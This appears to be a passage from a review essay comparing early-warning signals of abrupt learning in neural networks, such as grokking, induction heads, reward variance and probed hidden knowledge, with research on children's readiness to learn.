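A researcher can test how a network responds to a small change in its training instead of waiting for it to fluctuate. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) took two batches of training examples, A and B, and updated one copy of the network on A then B and another on B then A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the two update sizes. It is zero if the order makes no difference. Xu treats the defect as an early warning of grokking when it exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

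Xu tested this on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 networks that grokked on the first task, and in at least 14 of the 15 that grokked on the second. The alarm often came very early. In the slowest network on the command task, it went off at step 3,000, and the network grokked at step 115,000.

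An alarm this early is of limited use if it doesn't help predict when grokking will happen. On the bracket task, three networks with a learning rate of 0.001 all set off the alarm at step 200, but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the networks with earlier alarms grokked later. The alarms came at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the networks grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000 respectively.

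Xu also reports that the warning time is proportional to the grokking time raised to a power slightly above 1 (1.18 on the command task). But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce a similar result. It would give 1,000 steps of warning for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps for one that grokked at step 100,000, which implies an exponent of 1.17.

The rule could also give false alarms. In Xu's earlier work on arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. If the defect grew that much, it would meet the rule's tenfold requirement, though it might not exceed 20. The way the defect is defined could also cause false alarms. The distance between the two copies is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient, but Xu divides it by the sizes of two gradients. If the gradient shrinks tenfold while the curvature stays the same, the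 defect therefore rises tenfold. Gradients tend to shrink once a network has memorised its training examples, whether or not it later groks.

Xu's interventions provide better evidence that the defect is related to grokking. On the command task, networks grokked at about step 8,500 when noise was repeatedly added in directions that should increase the defect, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for ordinary networks. On the bracket task, a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. Similar pushes had no effect on arithmetic, but suppressing part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. As in the experiment that moved gear puzzles around the screen, disturbance can help cause a change even if it doesn't reliably predict one.

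Xu also tracked the share of the weights' movement that lies along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on the bracket and arithmetic tasks but only after grokking on the command task, so it does not always give advance warning.

### How widely the hidden states spread

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that doesn't require test questions or labelled data. The signal is the ratio β/βc, calculated from a network's hidden states, which are the patterns of internal activity that different inputs produce. Yang fits the hidden states with a clustering model in which every cluster is a round cloud of the same size. The precision, β, is one divided by the variance of a cloud. The critical precision, βc, is one divided by the variance of the hidden states in the direction where they are most spread out.

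For example, suppose the hidden states have a variance of 4 in their widest direction, so βc is 0.25. If each cloud has a variance of 10, β is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.4, so the clouds stay piled on top of one another. If each cloud has a variance of 2, β is 0.5 and the ratio is 2, so the pile is unstable and the clouds move apart to cover different groups of hidden states. The ratio passes 1 when the hidden states become more spread out than a single cloud. Yang uses the ratio as a warning in the same way as the variance of a weight, though only the variance measures fluctuation around a resting level.

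Yang trained an image network without labels for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, then repeated the training with four alterations. One removed sharpening, a step that makes the training targets more decisive. In that run, the ratio clearly differed from its value in the normal run by epoch 2. Cluster accuracy, which measures how well groups of hidden states match the real image categories, differed only by epoch 10, about eight epochs later. It ended at about 25 per cent in the altered network, compared with 55 per cent in the normal one.

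In another altered run, Yang used batches of 32 images instead of 256. The ratio again departed from normal at epoch 2, but this network finished at about 70 per cent, better than the normal one. So an early departure preceded decline in one case and improvement in the other. The remaining two altered networks collapsed from the start, so they provide no evidence about lead time.

Yang cautions that each condition had only one seed and that the thresholds for a departure were chosen afterwards. With only one normal run, it is also unknown how often other normal runs would set off the alarm. In Howe's work, a different signal that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before grokking, but it raised false alarms in new runs and turned out to be largely detecting Howe's own changes to the training. Yang's ratio may likewise have responded to the missing sharpening and the smaller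 batches.

Yang's grokking experiments are a better test of whether the ratio can warn of an abrupt change. The ratio passed 1 within about the first 60 steps in all 15 runs, including three without weight decay that hadn't grokked by step 50,000. As a warning of grokking, the crossing was therefore a false alarm in every run that didn't grok. A higher threshold wouldn't have helped, because those three runs ended with higher ratios than any run that grokked.

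Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which a network becomes able to grok, and uses weight decay to estimate how long grokking will then take. The average delay ranged from 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 with 0.1. But researchers choose the weight decay before training, so the ratio adds little to this forecast. Some of the three networks that failed might have grokked later, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 hadn't grokked by step 50,000 either.

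The lottery in the title refers to a separate finding about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break another network's hidden states into many features. Yang measured how consistently each feature responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. Before the clouds began to separate, a feature's score was almost unrelated to its final score. By 5 per cent of the way through training, the correlation was 0.41, and the top tenth of features at that point finished with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth. This is useful for picking out promising features early, but it predicts a feature's later score from its current score on the same measure.

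### Signals that arrive with the change

Some measurements peak or jump while a network is changing, so they are useful for identifying a transition but not for predicting it. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and drew a link between any two neurons whose activity was strongly correlated. The number of links rose quickly, peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

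By step 100, accuracy had already risen rapidly and the average loss had dropped from above 2.22 to below 0.4, so the peak came near the end of the fastest learning. The loss also fell smoothly before step 100 and fluctuated more afterwards, which is the opposite of what an early warning would require. Liu and Wang compared networks of different sizes and training settings, but to estimate a false-alarm rate they would need to compare networks that learned with networks that didn't. The peak also faded in larger networks, so anyone relying on it might miss the transition there.

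Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words, how many were real words, and how much the word counts varied relative to chance. These measures shifted together as the model went from random fragments to coherent words, while the loss curves showed no obvious break. But the measures describe the new ability itself, so they couldn't have given advance warning of it. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated either, because the study followed only one model, which did make the transition.

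A measure closer to variability in children also comes too late to signal readiness. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) describes switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much its test accuracy varies. This variation peaks during grokking, which is partly expected because accuracy has the most room to vary when it is middling.

A network can also be highly sensitive to disturbance long before it has settled on anything. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, trained two copies of an image classifier identically, except that they changed one copy's weights very slightly at a chosen step. They then measured the disagreement rate, the share of test images that the copies classified differently. In one type of network, a change made before about step 2,500 led to substantial disagreement later, while a change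 made after that had much less effect.

This looks like the oversized response on van der Maas and Molenaar's list, but here it occurs at the beginning of training, before the network settles down. It can't serve as a warning in this form, because the researchers had to continue training both copies to find out how sensitive they had been. Both types of network in the experiment went through this change, so the experiment has no case without a transition and can't give a false-alarm rate.

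### Forecasts tested on networks that cannot succeed

Howe's experiments with language models are a much stricter test of an early warning. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds and tried to predict when each would start to copy repeated text, an ability that depends on induction heads. The formula from Aoyama's group gives the same time for all 30 because it uses only the training settings. Howe instead watched for the attention head that induction heads rely on, which looks at the previous token, so the predictions were based on internal progress rather than fluctuation.

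The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm typically came 975 steps earlier. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the correct time for all the other 15. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, with a correlation of 0.977 in both cases. But that rule typically gave only 50 steps of warning, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. The models also got slightly better at copying before the jump, but this improvement was unrelated to when the jump came.

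To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not develop the ability. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had a single layer, which is too few for induction heads. None set off the alarm. Howe then invented a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten more models that couldn't learn to copy, all of which set off the alarm. Also requiring that the model had started to copy slightly removed these false alarms and still gave about 1,900 steps of warning in the models that did learn.

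The gap between the alarm and the ability also depended on training settings. Halving the learning rate made it about 2.3 times longer, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap in the forecasts with a proportion, since the alarm tended to come after 84 per cent of the training steps needed to reach the ability. An alarm at step 5,000 would then predict the ability at around step 5,950. The new rule's forecast intervals were right for all five models trained with a learning rate that hadn't been used to develop the rule.

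These are small models, and the method only works when researchers already know which internal part an ability depends on. Fluctuations might be useful when they don't know this. A fair test would compare how much the loss, or the answers to fixed questions, varied over recent checkpoints in models that later gained an ability and in models modified so that they couldn't. Researchers would need to use the same learning rate and batch size in both groups, and check that the modification hadn't itself altered the noise or the curvature.

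## Mixed answers and hidden knowledge in a single checkpoint

Fluctuations between checkpoints depend partly on training settings such as the learning rate, a problem researchers can avoid by studying a single checkpoint. They can ask the network the same question many times and see how much its answers vary, which is the closest equivalent to counting a child's strategies. They can also compare its answers with the information in its internal activity, the closest equivalent to comparing a child's words with gestures.

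### Why training needs mixed answers

Reinforcement learning makes a network's higher-scoring answers more likely. In one common version, the network gives several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then subtracts the group's average from each score. Training makes an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

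Suppose one of eight answers is right. The average is 1/8, so the right answer gets 7/8 and each wrong answer gets −1/8. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every answer gets 0, so the network learns nothing from the question.

If the pass rate is p, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *MGE-PO* (2026) proves that mixed groups are most likely when p is one half.

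| Pass rate | Chance that all eight score alike | Variance, p(1 − p) | Gain per step, relative to a pass rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The last column is for the simplest possible learner, which has a single weight w and a pass rate p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), so a small training step changes w in proportion to p(1 − p) and p in proportion to p²(1 − p)².

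This can make learning look abrupt. The single-weight learner takes about 1.7 times as long to go from 1 to 5 per cent as from 5 to 95 per cent. An observer who checked only a few answers at a time would see a long run of failures and then rapid success.

Mixed answers help here because the training method works by comparing them. This explanation doesn't require the network to be in an unstable transitional state.

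### Choosing questions by their variability

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, used this idea to choose training questions. Before each training step, a network attempted every question in a large pool eight times. The researchers calculated p, the share of right answers, for each question and usually kept the quarter of the pool with the highest p(1 − p). They tried this with GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and with PPO and VinePPO, which compare results with an estimate of the expected score.

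| Method | Training questions | Reduction in steps needed to match the usual method's best accuracy | Final test accuracy, usual method | Final test accuracy, selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Competition mathematics | 2.5 times fewer | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | Grade-school mathematics | 1.9 times fewer | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | Competition mathematics | 3.2 times fewer | 22.8% | 24.9% |
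| VinePPO | Grade-school mathematics | 3.3 times fewer | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | A mixed set of 57,000 questions | 1.5 times fewer | 35.5% | 37.1% |

Training time falls less than the number of steps, because the extra attempts make each step slower. With PPO, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so using 2.5 times fewer steps made training about twice as fast. VinePPO already samples so many answers that the extra attempts added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

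Foster and colleagues also show, under some simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small step can't exceed p(1 − p) multiplied by another factor. High variance doesn't guarantee that the network will reach this limit. A network that guesses how an unseen coin landed will be right half the time, which gives the maximum variance, but it has nothing to learn.

The researchers also found that training on questions with mixed answers barely improved the performance of a model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, even though it still gave mixed answers to many questions. In the grade-school experiments, accuracy on the training questions approached 95 per cent, while accuracy on new questions stayed below 60 per cent. A network can therefore learn to answer the questions it used to get partly right without gaining much general understanding.

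Researchers measure p(1 − p) before the training step, but it adds no information beyond the pass rate, p. It can also miss early progress when each question gets only eight attempts. A question with a true pass rate of 5 per cent will show no successes 66 per cent of the time, and will then look the same as one the network can never solve.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes training a second model to predict how much the scores for each question will vary. Predicting the average pass rate wouldn't be enough, because an average of 50 per cent could mean either that the network gives mixed answers to every question, solving each one half the time, or that it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest.

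### When the scorer determines the variance

The variance of the scores also depends on the scorer. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training in which the scores come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They proved that learning is slow when the reward model's scores vary little, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Other things being equal, the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

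They tested this on a language model from the Pythia family, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They made a second version of the reward model that ranked answers in the same order but gave them more similar scores, which reduced the variance of the scores from 0.256 to 0.111. The language model improved more slowly with this version than with less accurate reward models whose scores varied more.

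Among the reward models the researchers compared, the variance at the start of training correlated at 0.83 with how much the language model's answers improved by the original standard after one pass through the training questions. Accuracy in ranking the language model's own answers correlated at −0.28 with that improvement. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The altered version is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the variance without changing the network or the order of its answers.

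The same network can thus be ready to learn from one scorer and not from another, much as mismatch has predicted learning from some lessons but not others. High variance also doesn't ensure that the network improves. In another experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains on its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so the answers didn't improve as much by the original standard.

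### Variety among wrong answers

The discordant children in the 1988 equivalence experiment had failed every pretest problem, so the closer comparison is with a network whose wrong answers vary. Foster's method can't detect this variation, because p(1 − p) is zero whenever every answer is wrong.

To test whether this variety predicts learning, researchers could find questions that a checkpoint always fails and calculate the entropy of its answers to each one. They could then train it on worked solutions and see which questions it learns to answer. Worked solutions would suit this test better than ordinary group scoring, which gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer is wrong. *MGE-PO* describes a way to treat answers differently even when they all score alike, but worked solutions would also be closer to the 1988 experiment, in which the children had a lesson instead of just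 having their answers scored.

Researchers would need to check that the pass rate was close to zero. Eight failures out of eight are compatible with a pass rate as high as 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A thousand failures out of a thousand would lower this limit to 0.3 per cent. Without this check, varied answers might seem to predict learning only because the network already got those questions right occasionally. Researchers can also calculate the probability a network gives to the right answer, which they can't do for a child, and check whether variety predicts learning better in combination with that probability than the probability does alone.

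### Answers that a network doesn't give

A network's internal activity may contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three language models with seven to nine billion weights. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't given it.

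The researchers then paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. One score was the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another was the probability that the model would reply "correct" when shown the answer and asked whether it was correct. A third came from a probe that read the model's internal activity while it processed the question and a proposed answer.

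One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code, and one model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The researchers illustrate the scoring with two right and four wrong answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs using the model's probabilities, in five when the model was asked to check the answers, and in all eight using the probe.

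The probe beat the other methods for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its score was 40 per cent higher than the best alternative's, ranging from 14 per cent higher for one model to 57 per cent higher for another. In about 7 per cent of questions, the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

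Group-scored training could hardly use this knowledge. If a right answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it will appear in fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight, so the training will almost never reward it. A network might contain the information it needs and still not be ready to learn from this kind of training.

Gekhman and colleagues found a difference between what the models encode and what they answer. They did not show that this difference is a sign of readiness to learn, because they did not train the models further to see whether hidden knowledge predicted which facts the models would learn to state.

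### Internal progress before success

Earlier research did follow networks over time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a small network that learned the same task as Kataria's networks, which was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the finished network represented each number as an angle at each of five frequencies, combined the angles of the two numbers, and gave the highest score to the answer that fitted best. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

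The researchers then went back to earlier checkpoints and removed the five frequencies from the network's output. At first this made little difference, because the network had only memorised its training examples. From about epoch 1,400, removing them increasingly harmed its performance on those examples, which showed that it was starting to rely on the general method. Its performance on new problems improved suddenly only after about epoch 9,400. So for about 8,000 epochs, the network was making progress that couldn't be seen from its answers.

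However, the researchers knew which frequencies to remove only because they had studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies matter. But this measure rose sharply only in the final phase, when performance on new problems was already improving. The team acknowledges that they couldn't predict when the change would happen. Howe's later forecasts did predict the timing, but they too relied on knowing the mechanism beforehand.

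### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Researchers can also test for a hidden ability by changing how they prompt a network. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps, while others never did.

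On the same checkpoints, the researchers also tried either exaggerating the blue in the request or adding a signal for blue directly to the network's internal activity. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. So in the runs that later succeeded with ordinary prompts, the network had the ability about 2,000 steps before those prompts could elicit it.

But the hidden ability appeared in every run, so it couldn't be used to predict which ones would succeed. In another experiment, using photographs of faces, a network still didn't produce women wearing hats in response to ordinary requests after two million training steps, although changing its internal activity had produced such images from about step 500,000. The runs that failed might have succeeded with more training, but the visible ability could have taken a very long time to appear.

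Park and colleagues also copied the request-processing part of a successful network into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary requests then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The network could already make small blue circles but hadn't learned to connect the request to that ability. It resembles a child who can express a strategy in gesture but can't yet put it into words.

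### How a probe differs from a gesture

A gesture–speech mismatch and hidden knowledge both involve a difference between two sources of information about one learner. The table compares how researchers find that difference in children and in Gekhman's study.

| | Gesture–speech mismatch | Hidden knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First source | The child's words | The answers a model gives, or its replies when asked to check an answer |
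| Second source | Gestures the child makes during the same explanation | Internal activity while the model processes an answer supplied by the researchers |
| How researchers interpret the second source | A dictionary based on other children's gestures and words | A probe trained on right and wrong answers to other questions |
| What counts as a difference | Any two different strategies, even if both are wrong | The probe ranks right answers above wrong ones more often |
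| Does it predict learning? | Sometimes, depending on the study and lesson | Not tested in this study |

Internal activity counts as hidden knowledge only when it favours the right answer, so hidden knowledge is more like a correct strategy that appears only in gesture than like mismatch in general. To look for two competing wrong ideas, researchers would need a probe that identifies which strategy the activity represents.

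A more serious objection is that a probe may learn to do the task itself. Suppose a network that can't add receives the numbers 3 and 4. Its internal activity will probably contain both numbers because they were in the question. A sufficiently complex probe could add them and output 7, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had computed the answer.

Gekhman's group reduced this risk by using a simple linear probe and keeping the test facts out of its training questions. The probe therefore couldn't have memorised whom a particular person married. It might still have learned to use general clues, such as whether two people's names come from the same country. The model could contain those clues without using them to choose an answer.

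Training the same type of probe on a network with random weights would show how much the probe can achieve with information straight from the question. Researchers could also alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether the network's answer changes. If it does, the network is more likely to be using the information in that activity.

A gesture doesn't raise the same problem, because it is the child's own act. Coders can misread it, but the child still decided where to point, and a teacher in the room can see the gesture and respond. A model's internal activity becomes visible only when a researcher chooses what to look for and builds a tool to read it.

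Park's interventions are less open to this objection because the network itself produces the image. Adding a signal for blue gives it some help, but the same signal didn't work in earlier checkpoints, so the network must have learned something in between. The procedure is closer to telling children to gesture than to watching them gesture spontaneously.

The closest equivalent to a mismatch may be a disagreement between how a model judges an answer when asked to check it and how likely it is to produce that answer, which can be measured without a probe. In Gekhman's study, asking a model to check answers always gave better rankings than using the probability that it would produce them. Similarly, children who rated answers to equations gave higher ratings to strategies they had only gestured than to strategies they had never expressed.

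Researchers could measure this disagreement at one checkpoint, using facts that the model doesn't state correctly, and then train the model on other facts. If the disagreement is a sign of readiness, the model should be more likely to begin stating facts it could already recognise than facts it couldn't. They would have to compare facts whose right answers had about the same probability at the start, since the model might otherwise learn some sooner just because it was already closer to giving the right answer.
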